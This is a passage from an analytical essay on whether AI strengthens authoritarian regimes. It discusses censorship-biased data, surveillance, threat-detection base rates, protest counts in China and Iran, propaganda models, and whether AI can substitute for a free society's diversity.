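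**Foreign data** can restore some of the accuracy lost to censorship. When Yang gave the model uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers, its accuracy improved significantly. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law is more doubtful. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he points out that people on Weibo use puns and code words that Chinese speakers abroad often don't, and says that in simulations, foreign data couldn't make up for the bias in domestic data. Both accounts can be right if foreign data help a good deal but don't remove all the bias. Law advises Chinese citizens who use Western platforms to write plainly there, so that the censors can't collect their code words.

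A regime that relies on foreign speech, like a planner who copies foreign prices, depends on other countries being free. In Caplan's world without free rivals, there would be no uncensored Twitter to draw on.

Censorship also affects more general AI tools. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government regularly blocks. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom and collective action. A program built on the Baidu version could misjudge whether someone who writes about democracy approves of it.

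*Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang) argues that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are not enough to solve the problem. That seems too strong a claim about censorship. Training on text from many countries exposes a large language model to plenty of dissent, and the model can often work out a new euphemism from context, as a human censor would. The claim is much more convincing about opinion. If a woman writes nothing about politics, no algorithm can tell from her posts whether she is contented or scared.

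The ruler could look at what a citizen does besides write. Fear changes what people write much more than it changes their faces, which is one reason Chinese companies have done so well in facial recognition. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reports that the economist David Yang and his colleagues found that police surveillance gives private firms in China huge amounts of data to train on. Fear affects travel, spending and phone calls less than writing but more than faces. A family that moves its savings abroad may lack confidence in the government, or it may just want better interest.

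A ruler can also get better data by punishing less speech. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that the Chinese state leaves the internet open enough to monitor opinion while preventing people from using it to organise. If people can safely complain about hospitals and local officials, the government will learn a good deal about both, but less about whether people want a different government, which Ceauşescu needed to know.

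### Officials and feedback loops

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI might turn a dictatorship's main handicap, the concentration of information in one place, into its decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace replied in *Spirals of Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI distorts a dictator's decisions. They make the familiar argument, among others, that officials falsify any figure their careers depend on, and that a computer that learns from false figures will repeat them.

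They also argue that AI can make its own errors worse. Suppose two districts are equally discontented, but by chance the police made 60 political arrests in one last year and 40 in the other. A system that learns from those records sends 60% of the officers to the first district. Those officers make about 60% of the arrests, so the new records seem to confirm the system's decision. If the system sends the district with more arrests an even larger share of officers than its share of arrests, the gap grows every year.

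This happens in democracies too, as their debate about predictive policing shows, but Farrell and his co-authors say that authoritarian regimes have far fewer ways for anyone to criticise the system openly. An American newspaper can publish the arrest figures, and a defendant can challenge them in court. A Chinese police chief who tells his superiors that the system they bought is wrong about his district may seem to be making excuses.

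A dictator could break this loop by sending some officers to districts at random and comparing what they find. He could do this without a free press, but he would need someone who wants to know the answer. Farrell says the essay made plausibility claims that nobody should stake their life on.

Human advisers can create a similar spiral. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a dictator who represses his opponents has more to lose if he falls, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones. This makes a disastrous decision more likely. An AI adviser might be both loyal and competent, which would help the dictator, but the people who build it have the same reasons as his other subordinates to make sure it doesn't upset him.

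It is also unclear how often ignorance of public opinion brings a regime down. One of Farrell's readers pointed out that China's communists have ruled since 1949 without especially good data, relying on informants and reports from local officials. The reader credited their survival to the cohesion that Levitsky and Way trace to revolution and civil war. If the reader is right, better information would help weakly organised regimes more than China's.

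### Finding one threat in ten thousand

A ruler may care less about the public mood than about who is plotting against him. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI cannot reliably identify these people, however good it becomes. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off score above which it flags someone. If the cut-off is too low, the state harasses and angers innocent people, and if it is too high, the state misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and expect governments to swing between the two errors, as they think China did when it suddenly abandoned its strict Covid controls in 2022.

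The dilemma is hardest when real threats are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and the system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. In a population of a million, it flags 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent people, which is 9,999. Only about 1% of the people it flags are real threats.

A better system would change this arithmetic by lowering the error rate, though Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change it. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the list would include about 10 innocent people, and roughly 90% of those flagged would be real threats.

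The state can also retest the people on the list. The table assumes that each new check is 99% accurate and that its errors are independent of those in the other checks.

| Checks passed | Threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

This is why doctors repeat a positive test for a rare disease before they operate. So rarity alone doesn't stop the police, and Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument needs another basis.

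The weakest assumption in the table is that the checks make their errors independently. A dissident's innocent brother phones her every week, visits her flat and shares her surname, so he may look suspicious to every system the police use. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the first check would also be flagged by every other check, about 1,000 innocent people stay on the list however many checks the police add, and real threats never make up more than about 9% of it. To do better, the police would need a different kind of evidence, such as an informer in the room.

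Unlike patients taking a medical test, opponents also try to avoid detection. Anastasopoulos and Lian stress that people leave their phones at home, change their slang or meet in person once they learn what the system looks for. If careful plotters had an even chance of escaping each check, both checks would catch only 25 of the 100. Adding checks would then reduce false alarms but miss more real threats, which is the calibration dilemma again. A future AI system might detect today's evasions, but people would invent others, and the system would have very little evidence against a plotter who has told nobody and written nothing down.

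How much a false alarm matters depends on what the state does about it. East Germany had about 16 million people, so a single check of everyone at 99% accuracy would have flagged about 160,000. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and could have looked into all of them. A list on which one person in 100 is a threat is useless for deciding whom to arrest but excellent for deciding whom to watch, because threats are a hundred times more common on it than in the population as a whole.

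Some governments have arrested everyone on their lists of suspects despite the errors in them. In 1937 Stalin's government gave each Soviet region quotas of people to shoot or imprison, with little concern for who was guilty, and the regime lasted another 54 years. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* lists AI risk scoring of Uyghurs in the Chinese region of Xinjiang among the forms of control that work exactly as intended. Uyghurs are a large part of Xinjiang's population but a very small share of China's. Wrongly flagging officers, engineers and party members in Beijing at the same rate would make enemies of people the regime needs.

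Officials can also trigger false alarms for their own purposes. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned angry depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of the system, and for the government in Beijing it was one, because its infection data now included people flagged only to keep them from protesting. Human analysts still set the cut-offs in many systems. Law cites leaked documents on censorship technology that China exports, in which analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity, so they can set it to suit themselves.

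### Measuring the mood

Rarity is much less of a problem when the ruler only wants to know how many people are discontented, because discontent is common and he doesn't need to be right about any particular person.

Suppose 40% of citizens are discontented and an AI system classifies 80% of people correctly. It labels 44% of the population as discontented (32% who are and 12% who aren't). An analyst who knows the error rate can recover the true share by calculating (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40, even though the system makes too many mistakes to be useful for choosing whom to arrest.

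But the analyst has to know the error rate. To measure it, he needs people whose real opinions he has learned in some other way, and fear makes people hide those opinions. Suppose he measured it in calmer times, and people have since become more careful, so the system now recognises only half of the discontented. It labels 32% of the population as discontented. The analyst applies his old correction and tells the ruler that the figure is 20%, when it is still 40%.

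He might notice the problem if he had a source that people trusted, such as a foreign polling company or an anonymous survey. Some people already confide in chatbots, and a state that could read those conversations would learn things that nobody posts on Weibo. This would probably work only until people suspected it. A government that wants to frighten people tells them that its AI monitors everything, and those who believe it will be careful with the chatbot too.

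## Whether AI surveillance, censorship and propaganda prevent revolt

A ruler who knows only roughly what people think can still keep power by stopping them from acting together. Police states have always put much of their effort into this, and AI makes a good deal of that work cheaper.

### Why people wait for one another

A revolt is a coordination problem, meaning each person's best choice depends on what she expects others to do. Suppose the police in a city can arrest 500 people in an evening. If 1,000 people march, each has a 50% chance of arrest, but if 100,000 march, the chance is 0.5%. People are therefore more willing to march when they expect a large crowd, so expectations of a large or small turnout tend to come true.

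As in Kuran's account, even people who hate the government wait to protest until they expect others to join them. A crowd in a square creates that expectation, because everyone there can see how many people have come and knows that the others can see it too.

In the earlier example of ten people who all disliked the government, one protester set off a chain that brought out the other nine. Surveillance can break the chain by helping the police find her before she leaves home. Censorship lets her protest but hides it from the neighbour who would have joined her. Propaganda may lead the neighbour to think better of the government or decide that it is too strong to beat.

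Facial recognition also makes a large crowd less safe for the people in it. Suppose 100,000 people march and the police arrest 500 of them that day, a risk of 0.5% each. Without facial recognition, a marcher who gets home has probably escaped. If the police can identify people from video, they can go on arresting 500 a day for two months, which brings the total to 30,000 and the risk to 30%. They would still need enough officers and cells.

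People may stay at home because they believe the cameras will identify them, even if the police could never arrest everyone who protested. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They think the bluff can stop working once people see the system fail. It would probably keep some of its effect, though, since someone who learns that the cameras miss half of all faces still has an even chance of being identified.

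### What AI now does for censors and police

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how China uses the newer systems. Ryan and colleagues wrote it for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group. They tested Chinese language models, read procurement documents and job advertisements, and concluded that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Automated systems scan huge numbers of posts and delete banned material within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements, though Ryan and colleagues expect them to need fewer in future.

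The speed of censorship matters because news of a protest spreads by copying. If a video starts with one viewer and the number of people who have seen it doubles every half-hour, about 4,000 people will have seen it if a censor takes six hours to find it, compared with four if the censor takes an hour.

Chinese law makes companies responsible for removing forbidden content from their sites. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of the country's largest technology companies, have built AI censorship systems and now sell them to smaller firms. The government can therefore demand strict censorship even from small companies that could not have built such systems themselves.

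AI could also remove the protection that some minorities get from their language. To follow conversations in Uyghur or Tibetan, police need officers who understand the language. Most commercial language models handle these languages badly, because companies have little to gain by improving them. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state is therefore supporting models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling what people write and say.

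Chatbots come under similar controls. A Chinese national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and fewer than 5% of harmless ones. An accompanying set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

Chinese models hide information about past protests, which may matter more than whether they help organise new ones, since an organiser can probably work out how to hold a demonstration without a chatbot. Someone who doesn't know how many people protested in China in 1989 has less reason to expect that people would do so again. Ryan and colleagues showed several models a set of 200 images, including pictures of the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the Hong Kong protests of 2019. The Chinese models often refused to describe the pictures or left out the sensitive details. Some refused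 even on servers run by American companies, which suggests that the censorship is part of the model itself. ChatGPT also softened some of its answers, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

AI companies outside China have found users who wanted help with monitoring people. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, including one whose user wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs' movements. According to a weekly brief from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, Anthropic disclosed that an operation aligned with the Chinese government had used its model Claude to compile dossiers on religious and diaspora groups. These cases show that people working for the state want such tools, but show little about how well the tools work.

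*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems that governments use, including a police platform in Xinjiang, and argues that much of the danger comes from linking government records. A camera that recognises a face is far more useful to the police if the same system contains that person's address, travel and phone records. Linking records depends more on administrative work than on advanced models, so a government with badly organised records might gain less from AI than China has.

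### Whether surveillance reduces protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that facial recognition suppresses unrest. It links news reports of unrest in China to police purchases and to the software that AI companies produced. The data include 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government contracts (Dizikes, 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*).

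In the three months after unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition software and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs. Police forces that had bought more of this technology later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so simply comparing protest before and after these purchases would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police can't influence. Weather that favours protest produced less unrest where the police had built up more facial recognition. AI that other branches of government had bought made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some places being richer or more modern.

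Unlike the weather, AI purchases are not random, so police forces that buy a lot of AI may also be better at stopping protests in other ways. The unrest data also depend on news coverage, so if police who invest in cameras put more pressure on local reporters, part of the apparent fall in protest may be a fall in reporting. Beraja and colleagues accept that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest, and they don't claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI.

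They also found that the police contracts helped the AI industry. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting, and their competitors did not seem to suffer. In this case the ruler wants the invention, pays for it and gets a better version later, whereas economists have usually expected dictatorships to hold back innovation because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. However, most of the new products were small improvements, and an industry that is good at facial recognition won't necessarily be good at other kinds of work.

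In a 2021 article, the political scientist Xu Xu argued that a ruler who can't tell which citizens are his dangerous opponents has to keep nearly everyone fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. If surveillance shows him who the opponents are, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that got digital surveillance systems at different times. Counties with the systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

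This makes citizens worse off, but it may not make the regime safer. Arresting an activist who was willing to march alone prevents others from following, but neglecting everyone else gives them more reason to join the next person who tries. If surveillance fails in a crisis, the protest could then be larger than it would have been without the arrests.

Some monitoring affects people who are not demanding political change. HRIC (2026) describes a group on WeChat, China's main messaging service, whose members were planning a vigil in Melbourne for a man who had died there while working as a delivery rider. Chinese police contacted at least three of them or their parents in China. It is not publicly known whether software, a moderator or an informer alerted the police, but in any case organising even a vigil abroad now puts the members' families at risk.

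### What censors delete

The best-known study of Chinese censorship is by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. In 2011 they downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites soon after they appeared, then checked which ones the censors had removed. Harsh criticism of the government was no more likely to be removed than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring people together, including posts that took the government's side. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation sent crowds to buy salt in one Chinese province. Censors removed posts about the rush, although it had little to do with politics.

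King, Pan and Roberts later tested this experimentally by submitting their own posts to 100 Chinese sites, and again found that censors targeted posts about collective action more than posts criticizing the government. Censoring this way makes sense if the main danger to a ruler is citizens coordinating with each other.

More recent evidence fits this only partly. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) examined 2,970 posts about protests published on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, between June and December 2025. By late January 2026, about two-thirds were no longer available.

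| What the post showed | Share deleted |
|---|---|
| Violence against protesters | 81% |
| A protest by people petitioning the government | 80% |
| A protest in Beijing | 80% |
| A protest in Xinjiang | 79% |
| Police detaining protesters | 78% |
| A protest by victims of injury or their families | 75% |
| All posts about protests | About 67% |

The true rates may be higher, because researchers can only study posts that stay online long enough to be found. Most of the deleted posts from Beijing and Xinjiang were about labour disputes, which are less sensitive elsewhere. Censors therefore seem to consider where a protest happens and how much sympathy it might arouse, as well as whether people are gathering.

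In February 2026 China's internet regulator went further and told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that Douyin had half as many protest posts from March to June as before the campaign. The authorities also punished at least ten people for "spreading rumors" about the number of deaths in a mudslide on the Tibetan border that August, according to HRIC (2026).

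Censors find it harder to suppress a mood than news of an event. HRIC reports on a leaked order that told platforms to find copies of a banned documentary clip by their digital fingerprints, but censors can't find posts expressing gloom about jobs and money this way. HRIC (2026) summarises a New York Times column by Li Yuan, who thinks pessimism is spreading on Chinese social media despite the censors, even as AI surveillance leaves less room for serious criticism. However, gloomy posts are much less dangerous to a ruler than posts giving the time and place of a protest.

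Censors can also draw attention to a post by deleting it. PRIO points out that people who notice the deletion may conclude that something important has happened. This matters less when software deletes the post so quickly that hardly anyone has seen it.

### Whether propaganda replaces force

Economists disagree about how propaganda and repression are related. Guriev and Treisman (2015) argue in *How Modern Dictators Survive* that many recent rulers have largely replaced violence with propaganda. In their model, the public doesn't know whether the dictator is competent and overthrows him if it decides that he is not. People judge his competence from their own living standards, state media, and what a better-informed elite says in private media. The dictator can improve his propaganda, censor the elite, bribe it or equip his police, but all of these use money that would otherwise raise living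 standards.

An incompetent dictator can survive for a long time this way if economic shocks aren't too large. He uses force against the public only when the other methods have failed, so people who see violence can infer that he is incompetent and in trouble. This would explain why censors in China are especially quick to remove videos of police beating protesters. The model also predicts more censorship in hard times. Guriev and Treisman's example is Turkey, where growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012 and the number of journalists in jail rose from four to 49.

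In this model, AI could make propaganda useless by making it cheaper. People take convincing propaganda seriously because an incompetent ruler has to spend a lot to fake success, and sometimes spends the money on something else. Suppose half of all rulers are competent and always look it, while the rest manage a convincing fake half the time. A citizen who sees convincing propaganda should then put the chance that her ruler is competent at two-thirds. If AI lets every incompetent ruler fake success for free, she learns nothing from the propaganda, and the chance stays at one-half.

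Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argue that repression makes propaganda more effective. In their model, a ruler controls how often the media praise him when he doesn't deserve it. If they praise him too often, people stop believing them. But people who expect to be punished for opposing him need less convincing to go along with him.

A simplified version, in which all citizens start with the same opinion, shows how this works. Everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that the ruler is good. The media always praise a good ruler, and praise a bad one with probability β, so after hearing praise people put the chance that he is good at

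0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7β).

Without repression, people support him only if that chance is at least 60%. Punishment lowers the requirement to 40%.

| | How often the media can praise a bad ruler | Chance that people support the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| No repression | 29% | 50% |
| Punishment for opposing him | 64% | 75% |

Gitmez and Sonin find that propaganda and repression also increase together when citizens have different opinions. The same happens when the ruler first removes the most sceptical people, because those who remain are easier to persuade. Their example is Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where the government strengthened propaganda by shutting down independent media and increased repression by giving opposition politicians prison terms of 8 to 25 years.

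Recent figures from China also fit Gitmez and Sonin's account better. Freedom House recorded some form of repression in at least 25% of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13% in 2023. Censorship also became stricter in that period. But a weak economy could have caused both changes, as Guriev and Treisman would expect.

Gitmez and Sonin also find that if people choose which sources to follow, private messages tailored to each person persuade no more of them than a single public message would. This counts against the idea that AI is so useful to autocracies because it can personalize propaganda. But the result assumes that people can choose their sources, and a government that knew each person's doubts and controlled what appeared on her screen would not have to allow that.

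Both models treat citizens as careful reasoners who discount what a biased source tells them. Real propaganda often tries to distract people rather than persuade them. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to cheer for the country and change the subject. A language model could write such comments at almost no cost, and the comments don't need to convince anyone if they bury the post that gives the time of a march.

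Propaganda can also deter people from protesting even if they don't believe it. In a 2015 study, the political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese students and found that those with more exposure to political education were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to join protests. Huang's explanation is that only a strong state has the resources to make everyone sit through so much propaganda. AI videos that are cheap to make would not demonstrate strength in this way, but forcing everyone to watch them still would.

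### What protest counts can show

AI surveillance, censorship and propaganda do not prevent all protests in China. The China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project that searches Chinese social media and news for protests, recorded 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, an increase of 44%. A PRIO article interpreted the increase as a sign that digital control has been less effective than promised. Kevin Slaten, who leads the project, co-wrote the article, so it is not an independent check on the data.

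The numbers then fell. The project recorded 846 events from April to June 2026, 45% fewer than in the same months of 2025. From July to September it recorded 948, according to 聯合新聞網's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That was about 32% fewer than the 1,392 that Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) counted in the same months of 2025.

Freedom House attributes much of the spring fall in recorded protests to censorship. That is plausible, because it estimates that protest posts fell by 50%, about as much as recorded protests did. But censorship also makes the earlier 44% rise doubtful. Another campaign reduced the number of protest posts at the start of 2024, and if its effects had worn off by 2025, some of the rise came from protests becoming easier to find.

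The project records only a small share of protests. It estimates that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year, which would mean that it recorded about one in 20 in 2025. Slaten, quoted in Tibetan Review (2026), also says that real protests far outnumber those his team captures.

The government's own figures are better evidence that discontent has grown. Labour offices received 665,000 disputes over pay in 2024, up from 109,000 in 2007, although slightly fewer people had jobs. Surveillance could still have prevented many protests. If a recession doubled the number of planned protests from 100 to 200, and police used surveillance to stop 40% of them, an observer would see protests rise by a fifth, to 120, but would not see the 80 that were prevented. The weather study by Beraja and colleagues is more informative than a count of protests because it compares places under similar pressure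 to protest.

More protest also doesn't necessarily mean a weaker regime. Workers led 54% of the events recorded in the last quarter of 2025, and many of them wanted wages their employer owed them. Such disputes don't easily spread to people with other employers. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has even argued that the Chinese government gains by tolerating narrow economic protests, because it learns from them which local officials are causing trouble before the anger spreads.

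Protests about a stranger's suffering have more potential to spread. Freedom House has found at least 28 cases since 2024 in which a death or other personal tragedy led hundreds of people to protest, usually against local officials. People who had never met the victim could share the anger and join in without belonging to an organisation that the police might have been watching.

### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

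China's Covid controls gave most of the country the same grievance at the same time. A health code on people's phones showed green, yellow or red, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. In October 2022 a protester hung banners from a bridge in Beijing. They denounced the controls and called Xi Jinping a dictator. In November a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, and many Chinese blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims. Protests broke out in several cities.

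Many of the protesters held up blank sheets of paper. People understood what the paper meant, but there were no words on it for the censors' filters to detect. The police were used to looking for particular troublemakers, and these protests had few leaders to arrest. AI had made the system easier to enforce, but the system had also, in effect, coordinated the protesters, because people in Shanghai knew what people in Beijing were angry about.

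On 7 December the government lifted most of the controls, and the Communist Party remained in power. The protests were probably only part of the reason for lifting them, since the controls were also damaging the economy and becoming harder to administer. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but the evidence it provided helped police detain some of the participants afterwards.

Iran's rulers had AI surveillance but still resorted to force against protesters. After the 2022 protests, they installed AI cameras to detect women who weren't wearing headscarves, but many women continued to go without them. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The government cut off the internet, which suggests that it did not trust its censors to remove the right posts. Its forces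 then fired on the crowds.

Nobody knows how many people they killed. The Iranian government acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, including members of its own forces. HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had verified about 7,000 within weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. Estimates that high rely partly on anonymous officials, and the internet shutdown made all of them hard to check.

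Iran's surveillance was less advanced than China's, so its failure doesn't show that better systems would fail too. Famous uprisings are also a biased sample for judging surveillance, because an uprising that the police prevented never becomes famous. But Iran does show that a regime can lose control of the streets and survive, if enough armed men are willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that foreign Shia militias took part in the killing, which suggests the government did not want to depend on Iranian soldiers alone.

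## Whether AI can replace the diversity of a free society

Police who stop people from organising also stop them from arguing, so a ruler can lose much of the benefit of diverse ideas and methods. Diversity produces ideas that nobody in charge would have thought of. It catches errors, because people who think differently are less likely to make the same mistake. It also keeps several methods in use, so an alternative is ready when conditions change. If AI could provide all three benefits inside a closed regime, a ruler could silence his people and still learn, adapt and correct his mistakes.

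### Discovery, criticism and spare options

Hayek's 1945 essay was about knowledge that already exists but is scattered. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he turned to facts that nobody knows yet. He said it would be absurd to hold a race or an examination if we already knew who would win. Competition among firms likewise serves to find out which goods are worth making and who can make them most cheaply.

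Nobody can therefore measure how well competition works by comparing its results with the right answer. Hayek accepted this and thought we can observe only whether societies that use competition discover more than others. He believed history clearly shows that they do, but this evidence is weaker than he made it sound, because those societies also differed from others in their laws, wealth and schools.

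In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper wrote about the second service, catching errors. In his view, people learn by proposing solutions and letting others look for faults. A government that remakes a whole society at once can't learn this way, because so many things change together that nobody can tell which change did the damage. It also has to silence complaints to carry out its plan, so it doesn't hear about the damage. Popper preferred small reforms that a government can undo, and he judged political systems by whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

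Farming shows the value of spare options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that planting a single crop variety everywhere gives the best harvest in normal conditions but exposes every field to the same disease. Suppose variety A yields 100 tonnes in a normal year and 20 in a year of blight, while variety B always yields 80. If blight comes one year in ten, A yields 92 tonnes on average, so a planner who looks only at averages will plant only A. But if people starve when the harvest falls below 50 tonnes, the country should plant half its land with each variety. The average harvest falls to 86 tonnes, but a blight year still yields 50, which is enough to prevent starvation.

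In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page argued mathematically that diversity can matter more than ability. They simulated problem solvers searching a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three step sizes and moved forward whenever one of them led to a higher value. When one solver got stuck, the next carried on from the same point. A team of the ten best individual solvers reached about 92.6 on average, but a team of ten chosen at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

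Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that its conclusion follows almost entirely from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that somebody in the population can improve on any solution except the best one. It then compares a large random group with what are in effect many copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same places. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity.

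She is right that the theorem has little bearing on human teams, since the most capable people are never identical. But a ruler who replaced his experts with many copies of the best available AI model would have a team much like the one that loses in the theorem.

### Who has to approve an idea

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of making decisions. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in a chain of officials approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve it on their own. An inventor rejected by one bank can try another, but a Soviet inventor whose ministry said no usually had no one else to ask.

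Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 40% of bad ones.

| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 40% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 64% | 16% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can approve | 96% | 64% |
| Two copies that always agree, under either rule | 80% | 40% |

Which rule is better depends on how much good projects gain and bad ones lose. Switching from the hierarchy to the polyarchy raises the acceptance rate by 32 percentage points for good projects and 48 for bad ones. If half of all projects are good, the polyarchy is better when a good project gains more than 1.5 times as much as a bad one loses. This is often true of new products, because most failures lose little and a few successes earn a fortune, but it is less likely to be true of nuclear reactors. Sah and Stiglitz found the conditions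 that favour polyarchy more plausible overall.

*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system. One reason is that a very capable person at the top improves appointments throughout the system, while an incapable one does widespread harm. This matters for durability because a regime can have several good leaders in a row and then collapse under a bad one.

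Adding more reviewers can help under either rule. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, mentions a theorem by Moore and Shannon that engineers can build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts if they use enough of them. He thought it had little relevance to organisations, because complete reliability would require infinitely many parts, at infinite cost. AI weakens that objection by making reviewers very cheap. But the theorem also requires the parts to fail independently, so adding reviewers does not help if they always agree.

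### Experiments under one party

A country can try several policies at once without free elections. *Coordinating Reforms in Transition Economies* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 1999) contrasts two ways of organising a planned economy. The Soviet Union relied mainly on specialised ministries (the "U-form"), so one ministry might make tractors for the whole country and another fertiliser. China relied more on provinces and counties that each had their own farms and factories (the "M-form").

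The parts of a reform have to fit together. A Soviet region that wanted to try family farming would have needed small tractors from one ministry and fertiliser from another, and officials in Moscow would have had to coordinate the two ministries. A Chinese county could arrange much of this itself. China could therefore test a reform in one place before extending it, while the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe tended to change everything at once.

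Testing a reform before adopting it nationwide can be worth a lot. Suppose a reform has a 30% chance of success, and would gain 100 if it worked nationwide and lose 100 if it failed. Introducing it everywhere at once loses 40 on average. If the government first tries it in one of 30 similar provinces and expands it only if it works, a failure loses only about 3, and the average result is a gain of about 28.

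But local autonomy has drawbacks. In *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005), the M-form is worse at making its units compatible with one another and gains less from specialisation. Khrushchev ran into such problems after he replaced most industrial ministries with about 100 regional councils in 1957. The regions kept scarce materials for their own factories, and his successors brought the ministries back in 1965.

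Regions are also easier to compare than ministries. A ruler can learn little about the textile minister's competence from a bad year for steel, but neighbouring provinces face much the same circumstances, so the ruler can tell which governor is doing better. Maskin, Qian and Xu (1997), in *Incentives, Scale Economies and Organizational Form*, report that Chinese data meet the conditions this argument needs.

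One of China's most successful economic experiments began without permission in 1978, when 18 farming households in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up the collective's land at the risk of prison. Their harvest rose sharply, provincial leaders protected them, and within about five years nearly all Chinese farm families had similar contracts. The party also opened four special economic zones in 1980 to test foreign investment and freer markets.

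The party's policy trials are less reliable than they look. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined 633 trials and found that more than 80% were in areas richer than average. Local officials who wanted promotion also put extra effort into making a trial succeed, and other places could not repeat that effort when the policy spread. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. AI could help by choosing sites at random and estimating how much of a trial's success came from extra money.

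AI could also coordinate ministries well enough for even a U-form economy to run small trials. But the same systems would make a village like Xiaogang much easier to catch. Within weeks, satellites and phone records would have shown that families were working separate plots, and officials who saw this might have had to stop it. The ruler would then get better results from the trials he ordered, but fewer results from trials he would have forbidden.

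Some trials never spread because they threaten the party's power. In 1998 the township of Buyun in Sichuan let residents elect their township head directly. The central government called the election unconstitutional and did not extend the practice. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who has studied Chinese policy trials, has argued that such experiments became rarer as Xi Jinping moved more policy-making to the top.

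### The case for artificial rivals

A ruler who wants a second opinion today needs experts, who take years to train, want promotion, and may join his enemies. With enough computing power, he could have a hundred AI systems draft plans from different assumptions about the economy and another hundred criticize them. The critics would have no families to protect, so they would have less reason than human experts to hold back. Because only he would see their objections, the criticism would not show discontented citizens how many others agree with them. He could also keep rejected plans up to date and, with automated factories, switch to one much faster than a workforce could retrain.

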